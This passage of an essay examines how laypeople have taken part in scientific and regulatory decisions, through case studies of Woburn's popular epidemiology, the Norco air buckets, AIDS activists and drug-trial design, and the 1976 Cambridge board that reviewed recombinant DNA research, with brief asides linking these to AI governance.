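Epidemiology is the study of how disease is distributed in a population and what causes it. The sociologist Phil Brown, who interviewed the Woburn families, coined the term "popular epidemiology" for what they had done. Brown (1992), in *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination*, defines it as a process in which laypeople gather data and "direct and marshal the knowledge and resources of experts". They do this to understand, treat and prevent a disease and to get the contamination removed. In Collins and Evans's terms, the families had no contributory expertise in statistics, so they recruited people who had it.

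Brown found that laypeople and professionals disagreed about how good data must be and how much statistical significance matters. They disagreed partly because their mistakes have different consequences. A scientist who announces a false cause misleads other scientists and may ruin an innocent company, while a parent who waits for proof may go on giving a child contaminated water. Swan and Robins sided with the parents on this point, arguing that public health officials should treat an association like Woburn's as causal until further evidence suggests that the risk is trivial.

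Critics of popular epidemiology say that residents control the scientists. When an interviewer raised a similar worry in Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*, Brown replied that the scientists involved have high ethical standards and would ruin their careers if they faked data or let residents do so. This is a fair answer to a charge of fraud, but the Woburn critics worried about honest mistakes of memory, which need other safeguards, such as medical records. Brown's own account isn't detached, since the publisher of his and Mikkelsen's book on Woburn describes Mikkelsen as a psychiatric consultant to the families who sued.

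### Buckets of air in Norco

Norco is a small town on the Mississippi, west of New Orleans. Its Diamond neighbourhood, four streets with mostly Black residents, lay between a Shell refinery and a Shell chemical plant. In the late 1990s a residents' group, Concerned Citizens of Norco, began testing the air with sampling devices known as buckets, which activists had developed in California a few years earlier.

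The bucket is a homemade sampler with a plastic bag inside. The user pumps out the air and opens a valve, and outside air fills the bag over several minutes. She then sends the bag to a laboratory, which measures the chemicals in it. A bucket cost about $75 in 2015, while the steel canister professionals use cost about $2,000. Gwen Ottinger, who studies citizen science, explains in *The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy* that the bucket was designed this way because regulators' existing samplers either filled in seconds, so a change in the wind could carry the smell away, or collected air over many hours, which diluted the peak. Users also learned to rate smells out of ten and to sample only at seven or above, because a laboratory would probably detect nothing in weaker ones.

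Ottinger notes that official monitors in the United States are rarely located in the neighbourhoods closest to industry, often do not run around the clock, and tend to average out flares that last minutes or hours. For example, federal rules now require refineries to measure benzene at their boundaries, but each sample covers 14 days, and the refinery compares the average of 26 samples, about a year's worth, with the limit.

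If a chemical rises to 100 times its usual level for 15 minutes, the average for that day roughly doubles, but the average for the fortnight rises by only about 7 per cent, and the average for the year by less than a third of 1 per cent. The annual figure would therefore show almost no trace of an event that made neighbours wake up choking.

Ottinger (2010), in *Buckets of Resistance*, argues that standards both helped and hurt the people who used buckets. Experts gave residents' results some legitimacy because the residents followed some standard practices. Residents compared the results with published health-based screening levels, which set out how much of a chemical people can breathe before officials should look more closely. But those levels assumed long-term exposure, while a bucket held a few minutes of air, so experts could accept a measurement as genuine and still dismiss it as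 irrelevant to assessing air quality. Residents had used the long-term levels because they experienced the repeated releases as a chronic condition, and no standard existed for that kind of exposure.

The experts were right that a single bucket sample cannot show that the annual average is too high, particularly when residents sample only on the worst nights. But the worst nights could still be harmful even if the annual average was acceptable. Finding out would have required studying the health of people who repeatedly breathe short bursts of pollution, and Ottinger says that no study had examined the combined effects of such exposures.

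In 2002 Shell agreed to buy the homes of Diamond residents who wanted to leave. The buckets were only part of a long campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the measurements contributed. The residents did not change the state standards, which were based on averages, some over eight hours and some over a year. A new monitoring network that began work in Norco that autumn, at sites including two schools, also compared its results with those standards.

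### Six ways to narrow a community's role

Experts and officials can listen to a community and still limit what it contributes. The two disputes and the rules for cleaning up waste sites illustrate at least six ways they can do this.

1. Choosing the question. Regulators asked about average air quality over long periods, while people near the plants wanted to know about the nights when they could not breathe.
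2. Setting the standard of proof. With about 20 cases of leukaemia, the usual tests of significance could easily miss a real doubling of the risk.
3. Ruling on admissible evidence. Experts accepted that the buckets measured something and then excluded the results because the samples were too short.
4. Inviting comment after the draft. At federal waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies the options, chooses the one it prefers and then asks the public for comments. By contrast, the Woburn advisory council saw the state's research plan before it was final.
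5. Imposing cost and jargon. The Harvard survey would have been unaffordable without free labour. In St. Rose, another Louisiana town, a campaign group had to file a public records request to see nine days of air results, according to Louisiana Bucket Brigade's *Findings on IMTT/ Shell and the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality’s air sampling*, which asks what ordinary person would know how to do that.
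6. Reading objection as emotion. People heard Anne Anderson's suspicion about the water as a symptom of grief, much as the fiancé's father in Fricker's example heard Marge Sherwood's suspicion as female intuition.

Experts often have good reasons for the second and third. Someone has to reject weak evidence, and critics of the Harvard survey helped by showing how much its findings depended on one child. But experts go wrong when they set a standard that no feasible study could meet, or reject a measurement without saying what the community could measure instead. Only the sixth has no good justification, because a grieving mother can still be right about the water.

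### Undone science

*Undone Science* (2010), by the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues including Ottinger, describes research that social movements or civic groups think worth doing but that nobody has funded or finished. Research on repeated short exposures was undone science in Norco. So was matching the sick children's homes in Woburn to the water they had received, until the Harvard team did it.

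The idea explains why "there is no evidence of harm" can be true and still mislead. Swan and Robins likewise complain that people had long argued that no data linked low-level pollution to ill health, while nobody supplied enough money to collect any. But research can also go undone because it is unlikely to give an answer. Some epidemiologists thought that studies like Woburn's should not be done because the likely increase in risk was too small to measure reliably. Swan and Robins disagreed, but they accepted that one study could never settle the matter and proposed combining many.

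### Race, waste and speaking for oneself

Race did not explain the pollution in Woburn, a mostly white city, but it did seem to matter in the places where the environmental justice movement began. In 1982 North Carolina put a landfill for soil contaminated with toxic industrial oils in Warren County, where most residents were Black, and police arrested more than 500 people who protested.

Five years later, the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, which compared postal districts with and without commercial hazardous-waste facilities. On average, minorities made up 24 per cent of the population in districts with one facility and 12 per cent in districts with none, and race was a better predictor of a facility's location than income. Other researchers later found no racial gap when they used smaller census tracts. A follow-up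 in 2007 counted everyone who lived within three kilometres of a facility, including people across a tract boundary, and again found a large gap. The result depended partly on how researchers defined a neighbourhood, which is both a technical choice and a choice about what question to ask. A gap by itself also does not show whether companies chose minority areas or minorities moved to where housing was cheap.

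*Social Science Collaboration with Environmental Health* credits the sociologist Robert Bullard with the first major book on the subject, *Dumping in Dixie*. In 1991 delegates to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit, in Washington, adopted 17 principles of environmental justice. One of them demands "the right to participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making", starting with the assessment of needs. This demand corresponds to at least "collaborate" on the IAP2 spectrum, so a comment period on a finished draft would not meet it.

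Activists also demanded that companies, governments and the large environmental organisations, whose staff were mostly white, let them speak for themselves. Some community groups have extended this demand to research, pressing universities to share control of it. *A Case Study of Community Involvement Influence on Policy Decisions* reports that community groups have struggled to trust government and university studies that they believe undervalue their suffering. In *Whose citizenship in “citizen science”?*, Hoover likewise traces the interest in community-made science to decades of conventional studies that left many poor and minority communities feeling powerless. Partnerships between scientists and communities continue. In *Community-engaged analysis of soil lead contamination near a historical metallurgy facility* (2026), scientists and a community organisation in Los Angeles measured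 lead in the soil around people's homes.

A community that represents itself still has to decide who will speak for it, because its residents may want different things. Anderson's neighbours were worried about house prices and did not want the same thing she did.

### Who pays for a community's adviser

The Woburn families got their statisticians through a chance invitation, which most communities can't count on. The United States has two main ways of paying for independent advice, and both leave gaps.

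Congress created Technical Assistance Grants in 1986 for Superfund, the federal programme that cleans up the country's worst hazardous-waste sites. A group of affected residents can receive up to $50,000 at first, and sometimes more at a complicated site, to hire an adviser who explains the EPA's documents and helps the group respond. The residents choose the adviser, a power that Arnstein thought a working partnership needed.

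The conditions for a grant are demanding for volunteers. The site must be on the EPA's National Priorities List, or proposed for it with work already under way. The group must incorporate as a non-profit and normally contribute a fifth of the project's cost, although volunteers' time counts towards this share and the EPA can waive it. Only one group at each site can hold a grant at a time, so neighbours who disagree must share an adviser or go without one. Companies that may be liable for the pollution cannot apply, and neither can local governments or universities.

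The most important restriction is that the grant cannot pay for new data. An adviser can criticise the EPA's measurements but cannot use the grant to take new ones, so the grant would not have paid for the Harvard survey. It would not have helped in Norco either, because the residents were complaining about working plants, not an abandoned dump. For the same reason, it would not help people who live near the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis.

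The second way is intervenor compensation, which some states offer in cases about electricity, gas and other utilities. In California, a group that represents customers can take part in a case before the state's utilities commission and then claim the fees of its lawyers and expert witnesses. It has to show that it made a substantial contribution to the decision and that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship. The utility pays and recovers the money through customers' bills.

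This can pay for original analysis as well as explanation, so it is the stronger of the two. But the group usually has to do the work first and may not be reimbursed, which favours established organisations over newly formed neighbourhood committees. The commission that heard the group's arguments also decides whether they were worth paying for.

Federal support for environmental justice shrank sharply in 2025. On 21 January, President Trump revoked a 1994 order by President Clinton that required agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to the health and environment of minority and low-income people. In February the EPA took its public mapping tool, EJScreen, offline, although outside groups put up copies. In March it announced that it would close its environmental justice offices in Washington and all ten regions. The agency also cancelled hundreds of grants, and in July Congress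 withdrew the unspent money from a $3 billion environmental justice grant programme it had created in 2022.

An act of Congress authorises Superfund's grants, and state law authorises California's payments, so revoking the 1994 order did not abolish either. However, some of the federal grants that the EPA cancelled were for community air monitoring, which collects the kind of new data that Superfund's grants cannot pay for.

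## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

Unlike the families in Woburn, who recruited scientists to make their case, American AIDS activists in the late 1980s taught themselves enough medicine to argue with researchers about how to test drugs. They lived in cities across the country, and their connection was that they or their friends had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how the activists gained credibility, and *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) gives a longer history of the disputes.

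### Trials as experiments and as treatment

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is effective as well as safe. The accepted way to do this is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to get either the new drug or something else, often a placebo (a dummy pill that looks the same). Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if one group does better, the drug is the likely reason. In the 1980s, the trials and FDA review for a new drug typically took six to eight years.

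The rules that protect patients in trials came out of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, for example, US government doctors left some 400 black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* explains that officials afterwards saw taking part in an experiment as a sacrifice and tried to limit the risks. But many AIDS patients wanted to take risks. No approved drug acted against the virus until 1987, so a trial was often the only legal way to get a drug that might. Martin Delaney, who started a San Francisco group called Project Inform, had once taken an experimental drug that cured his hepatitis but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet, and he thought the cure was worth the harm.

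### Placebos, deaths, other medicines and eligibility

In 1986, researchers gave the drug AZT to 145 patients with AIDS or its symptoms and a placebo to another 137. They stopped the trial in September, when 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died. The FDA approved AZT the following March, although about a fifth of the patients who took it had needed blood transfusions.

Activists objected to giving placebos to people with a fatal disease. Doctors generally accept that a randomised trial is ethical only if they don't know which treatment is better. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, thought doctors already knew that AZT was better than a placebo, because it had stopped the virus multiplying in 15 of 19 patients in an earlier test. The researchers considered this weak evidence because the test had lasted six weeks and had no comparison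 group, and patients may feel and eat better simply because they are in a trial.

Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who opposed the placebos, suggested comparing patients on a new drug with the medical records of earlier patients. That can mislead when doctors are getting better at treating a disease, since later patients may live longer even if the new drug does nothing. Douglas Richman, one of the AZT researchers, said that AZT had not reduced infections in the first six weeks and had taken even longer to affect survival. He argued that without a placebo group, doctors would probably have concluded that AZT was toxic and useless.

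Richman's argument is strong, but it depends on patients following the rules, and some did not. Patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. When the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis. Others reportedly pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. The researchers said blood tests had found little cheating, but even moderate cheating can spoil a trial. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If half of the placebo group secretly takes it, deaths in that group fall to 15 per cent, and the researchers need about three and a half times as many patients to detect the difference.

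Activists also objected to using deaths as the measure of success. The AZT trial gave a clear answer only because people on the placebo died, and a trial in healthier patients would take much longer to give one. A later trial of AZT gave a placebo to 428 people who had the virus but no symptoms, and the researchers expected it to run for several years. Activists wanted quicker measures, such as the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that such a measure, called a surrogate endpoint, can replace survival only if a drug's effect on it reliably predicts the drug's effect on survival. A drug might raise CD4 counts and still shorten lives through its side effects.

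Researchers banned other medicines during a trial because otherwise they might not be able to tell which drug had caused an effect. In the trials of healthier patients, the ban covered drugs that could prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest infection AIDS patients caught. When one patient told his doctor about this rule, the doctor replied, "I don't believe you. Nobody would do that!" Activists pointed out that AIDS patients normally took several medicines, so a trial that banned other medicines would be a poor test of how a drug worked in practice.

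The rules on who could join trials caused similar anger. Terry Sutton, who had a viral infection of the eye, wanted to enter a trial of a drug he hoped would save his sight. The researchers excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection, which might have biased the results. His roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Early AIDS trials also enrolled mostly middle-class white men. A uniform group makes a drug's effect easier to detect, but the result may not hold for women or for people who inject drugs.

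The activists had a stronger case for loosening entry rules and letting participants take other medicines than for giving up placebos or survival data. The first two changes would bring in more patients and give them less reason to lie, so researchers could also benefit. Giving up placebos or survival data would produce answers sooner but make them less certain.

### How the activists became credible

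The most important of the four tactics Epstein identifies was learning the language of medicine. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP, the protest group behind many of the demonstrations. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, a fellow activist handed Brenda Lein a foot-high stack of papers on a single treatment, and she read it about ten times before it made sense. Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture to the researchers, but that Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor". In Collins and Evans's terms, the leading activists had acquired at least interactional expertise. Researchers then felt bound by their professional norms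 to answer the activists' arguments.

The activists also convinced researchers that they spoke for patients. A trial needs people who will enrol and follow the rules, and activists could tell researchers what patients would accept. They could also bring out more than 1,000 demonstrators, as they did at the FDA in 1988 and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, in 1990. Their claim to represent patients was open to question, because activists, people with HIV and people in trials were three groups that only partly overlapped. Michelle Roland, a former activist, said later: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

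The activists' arguments were often both moral and methodological. When they asked for trials to include women, drug users and ethnic minorities, they argued that everyone with the disease deserved a fair chance of getting a new drug, and that testing it on all kinds of patients would produce results that applied to them all. Researchers who preferred a uniform group then had to defend that choice against charges of both unfairness and poor science.

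Finally, the activists took sides in an existing argument among scientists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "pragmatic" trials, which test a drug under the untidy conditions of ordinary practice, from "fastidious" ones, which use similar patients and remove as much ambiguity as possible. James explained the distinction to his readers in 1988. By supporting pragmatic trials, the activists gained allies among doctors and statisticians, and opponents could not easily dismiss their position as ignorance of science.

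*Virtual diversity* gives most of the credit to what the activists learned. It argues that protest may have made scientists pay attention, but that the activists would not have changed established practice without enough expertise to propose workable trials. It presents this as a disagreement with Epstein, who it says credits political activism. The disagreement is smaller than that suggests, because Epstein says political muscle was necessary at times but not enough. Since the activists studied and protested during the same years, their case can't show whether study or protest alone would have worked.

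The activists also had unusual advantages. Gay communities already had organisations and experience of fighting for civil rights, and their members included many doctors, scientists and other professionals. Most of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men. Groups whose members are scattered rarely have comparable resources, so people harmed by AI may find it harder to organise in the same way.

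### Votes on committees and earlier access to drugs

In 1987 the NIH set up the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a network of researchers and research sites. Two years later, in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, ACT UP's New York chapter demanded full votes on every decision-making body in the federal AIDS programme. The chapter also complained that the NIH had no master strategy and relied on whatever studies individual researchers proposed.

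The activists got much of what they asked for. They became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversee AIDS drug development and gained places at the FDA's advisory meetings and on hospital ethics boards. Researchers broadened the entry criteria for trials, recruited more varied patients and let them take other medicines. Cancer researchers had already made many of these changes, and some of their statisticians had moved to AIDS trials, so part of the profession already knew how to do what the activists asked. Epstein describes the activists' power as advisory, even though they had votes.

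Some patients and doctors had also begun to run trials themselves. At the Community Research Initiative, which opened in New York in 1987, people with AIDS helped choose which drugs to test and set the policy on placebos. James argued that patients who had helped make the rules had less reason to cheat.

Access to experimental drugs changed as well. In 1989 officials and the manufacturer agreed to release ddI, a drug related to AZT, to some patients outside the ongoing trials. This became the prototype for a wider scheme called parallel track. The FDA approved ddI in 1991, relying heavily on CD4 counts. In 1992 it adopted accelerated approval, a general rule for serious diseases that lets it approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint if the manufacturer carries out further studies to confirm the benefit.

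Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for AIDS trials, came to agree with much of the activists' criticism. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he recalls that the old, rigid approach had worked well for other diseases but did not suit HIV, and that "the activists knew it".

Community members could have a seat on a committee and still be consulted late. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research*, an account of a project seeking a cure for HIV, reports that a community representative sits on the team designing one of the network's trials. It also reports that researchers have often nearly finished a study plan before they discuss it with community members. The EPA similarly chooses its preferred clean-up before it invites comments.

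### "Lay expert" and "lay lay" activists

The activists who learned the science grew apart from those who had not. Epstein describes this divide in terms borrowed from Gilbert Elbaz, whose study of ACT UP in New York distinguished "lay expert" activists from "lay lay" ones. The lay experts spent their time with researchers and came to share much of their outlook. Lay lay activists sometimes accused the lay experts of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent.

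Gay men continued to dominate treatment activism, even after the NIH required the community representatives in its trials network to reflect everyone affected by HIV. Other activists resented white men's easier access to officials and leading scientists. This resentment and arguments over whether to negotiate with the government at all contributed to formal splits in AIDS groups in several cities. Women did gain when pressure from activists led officials to add HIV-related conditions that affect women to the definition of AIDS. But poorer patients had less of the education, time and money that had helped the leading activists become experts. Epstein also notes that the memory of Tuskegee may have made African Americans less willing to enter trials.

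Epstein found little or no evidence that the activists who worked with officials had sold out, but their views did change. In 1988 ACT UP members wrote that it was unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos for conditions that had no effective treatment, and many called their earlier position naive. They may have absorbed the researchers' prejudices, but Richman's argument about AZT gave them a good reason to change their minds.

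### Doubts about faster access

Suramin was one early warning that a promising drug could do harm. It stopped HIV from infecting cells in the test tube, but in a trial it appeared to cause adrenal failure in several patients and may have hastened some deaths. The researchers later said the trial had kept a dangerous drug from large numbers of people, while some activists said the researchers had monitored the trial badly.

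The AZT trials showed how weak evidence can mislead. The American trial in people without symptoms ended ahead of schedule in 1989, after fewer people on AZT than on the placebo had developed AIDS, and doctors began to prescribe the drug more widely. In 1993 Concorde, a longer British, Irish and French trial, found that over about three years people who started AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than people who waited, although those who started early had higher CD4 counts. A regulator who looked only at CD4 counts would have overestimated the benefit of starting early.

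By then, some activists wanted more "hard data". In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had formed after leaving ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush into approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs, without a large trial. Other activists were furious at the prospect of delay. The FDA approved saquinavir in 1995, and American deaths from AIDS fell sharply once doctors began combining drugs of this class with older ones. Many more people would have died if the whole class had been delayed for long, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1994.

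The record is worse for some cancer drugs. UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking* reports research by the doctor Vinay Prasad, who found that the FDA was approving more drugs each year but that many of the new ones had not substantively improved patients' outcomes. The agency had let companies measure effects such as changes in tumour size, which often do not predict survival. Patient groups and the drug industry had both pressed for this. The industry can profit from an early approval even when the drug turns out not to help.

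## The Cambridge citizens who reviewed genetic research in 1976

In the summer of 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether a new kind of genetic experiment was too dangerous to carry out there. The residents had no experience comparable to the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of sheep or the AIDS activists' knowledge of what patients would put up with, because the experiments were new and had not made anyone ill. Their case tests whether people with no special knowledge of a risk can choose sensibly between experts who disagree about it.

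### Gene splicing and its possible dangers

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute over it, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) an enzyme, isolated in 1972, that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. These ends attach to any other DNA that the enzyme has cut. A researcher can use the enzyme to insert a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides.

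The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to give *E. coli* genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another scientist telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. The worry was that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the altered bacteria, that the bacteria might survive in the gut and spread to other people, and that the new genes might cause cancer or make infections resistant to antibiotics.

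Nobody had seen any of this happen. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* had been in use since the 1920s, and two British researchers had evidence that it rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. But nobody knew how likely an accident was, and Fredrickson points out that the experiments that could have shown this were the ones scientists most feared.

### The Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the work. Berg drew up the final guest list. About 90 of the guests were American, and nearly all were biologists. Four lawyers also attended, as did 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Few participants were women and virtually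 all were white, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

The organisers limited the agenda to safety. They excluded biological warfare, saying a 1972 treaty already dealt with it (South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch, says they also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research, so the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own, and asked them to continue the pause until the public had a say. The meeting never formally discussed the letter.

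That evening the lawyers warned that government would insist on a role and described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show they could settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. An NIH committee adopted it as interim rules within a day or so.

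One of the four non-scientists later brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), he reports that they agreed the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately limited it to safety. They were probably right, since 150 people could hardly have agreed in three and a half days about altering human beings. The organisers had a much weaker reason for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet Union had signed the biological weapons treaty and was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA anyway.

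Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting seem to have accepted this criticism. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, they put biological weapons on the programme and invited policymakers, social scientists and artists.

### A planned laboratory at Harvard

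The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest precautions, to P4, with the most, and called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university had announced a public meeting about it that February in a newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice described renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

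Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory. Scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of the mayor's secretaries saw. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also represented an industrial district whose residents had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces. He called public hearings and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities.

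After the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Scheffler describes the halt as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the halt by three months and then by another 30 days. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

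### How the city chose the board

The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), picked the members himself and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the people having the dispute and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He approached residents from different occupations and neighbourhoods instead. His letter lists nine members:

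- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a former councillor who had chaired the council's health committee
- a former mayor, now a businessman
- a structural engineer
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an urban and environmental policy programme at Tufts University

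Later newspaper accounts give seven or eight members, perhaps because some leave out the commissioner, to whom the board reported. None of the nine did genetic research, but five had worked in health care or overseen it, so the group was probably better prepared than a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would have been. Not everyone was neutral, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

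The board worked rather like a court. Its members met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the controversy. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The newspaper published these figures long afterwards, but they are plausible. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months, which would mean about 35 meetings of just under three hours each. The board could also ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports, and hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved.

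### What the board recommended

The board finished its report on 21 December 1976, and the council received it in January. The board concluded that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if the universities took further precautions. Vellucci proposed a total ban instead. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when the ban failed, Vellucci voted for the board's proposals with everyone else and filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977.

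The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal guidelines in several ways:

- It applied to everyone in the city, while the NIH could enforce its guidelines only on researchers it funded.
- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria that the NIH had certified as specially weakened. Anything that needed stricter containment was illegal.
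- Laboratories had to train all their staff, check whether altered bacteria resisted common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were living in workers' intestines.
- The safety committee that the NIH required at each institution had to include technicians and at least one outside resident whom the city's health board approved.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

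If the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, Cambridge scientists still needed the city committee's approval to follow the looser rules.

### Whether the residents judged well

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself", and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. But the board agreed with the NIH's experts on the main question, as it would have if it had simply deferred to them. The board's extra precautions are better evidence of independent judgement. Many of them protected laboratory workers or gave technicians and residents a way to see what was going on, which the scientists at Asilomar had not thought to do.

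The board depended on its witnesses for nearly all its facts. Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favoured the research argued more skilfully and had the existing data on their side. A layperson can easily confuse skilful argument with supporting data. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* warned that some scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, which could make them too optimistic. Cross-examination helps laypeople judge such testimony only if someone in the room knows enough to suggest the right questions, and in Cambridge the opponents included accomplished biologists.

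The members thought that being outsiders helped them. They wrote that sympathy for researchers who might lose money or staff had never influenced them, as it might have influenced the researchers' fellow scientists. That made them more independent, but it also made caution easier for them, because other people would bear the consequences. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delays, did important experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory. Harvard's laboratory was still a few days from opening in October 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978). The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of that year.

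By then scientists had largely dismissed the idea that the laboratory strain could turn into a dangerous germ. Fredrickson reports that about 15 years after Asilomar, none of the feared hazards had appeared. Luck and biology probably explain this more than containment does. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company said the bacteria were harmless.

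Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned later, and it is also unfair to judge the board that way. By that standard, a board that had approved everything without asking a question would look better. Given what people knew in 1976, allowing the research with extra precautions was reasonable.

Stronger evidence for local review came in 1980, when Biogen wanted to open a laboratory and the city reconvened the board. The board learned that many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes that were more than 100 years old and notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. National guidelines could not have dealt with this problem, because the people who wrote them had no reason to know about the pipes.

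### What the board left out

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board accepted this limit and said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its remit, although it said scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits among themselves. Nobody asked the residents to consider who would own the results, whether anyone should alter human genes, or how to keep the technique out of weapons.

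Sullivan had a good reason for the limit, since a city can close a laboratory but cannot set policy on human genetics. But the Asilomar conference had excluded the same questions, and Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. Each body could defend its narrow agenda, and as a result no public body with power over the research took up the broader questions.

The narrow remit also left the city poorly prepared for industry. The 1977 ordinance dealt with small university experiments, not factories. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that three former board members urged the new committee in late 1977 to carry out a broad review. In 1978 the city repealed the ordinance by accident, and by the spring of 1979 the committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Biogen's application exposed the accidental repeal. The company wanted settled rules before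 it spent millions of dollars, so it helped the city write new ones, which the council passed in 1981.

### Why the universities had to take the board seriously

Formally, the board could only advise the health commissioner, which puts it no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. Its advice mattered because the council could act on it. Massachusetts law gave cities broad power to prevent anything that might injure public health, and the state's highest court later confirmed that local health authorities could decide whether research was too risky for a town.

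Harvard also could not easily move its biologists elsewhere, while companies had more choice. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, settled in South San Francisco partly because it feared regulation in other towns. Biogen reminded Cambridge that the city was "only a preference", but stayed because its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

The halt gave both universities a reason to answer the board's questions and help it finish. Without the halt, the board would have been reviewing experiments already under way, which would have become harder to stop with each month of review. People who have recently called for slowing frontier AI also want time, but no city council could give it to them.

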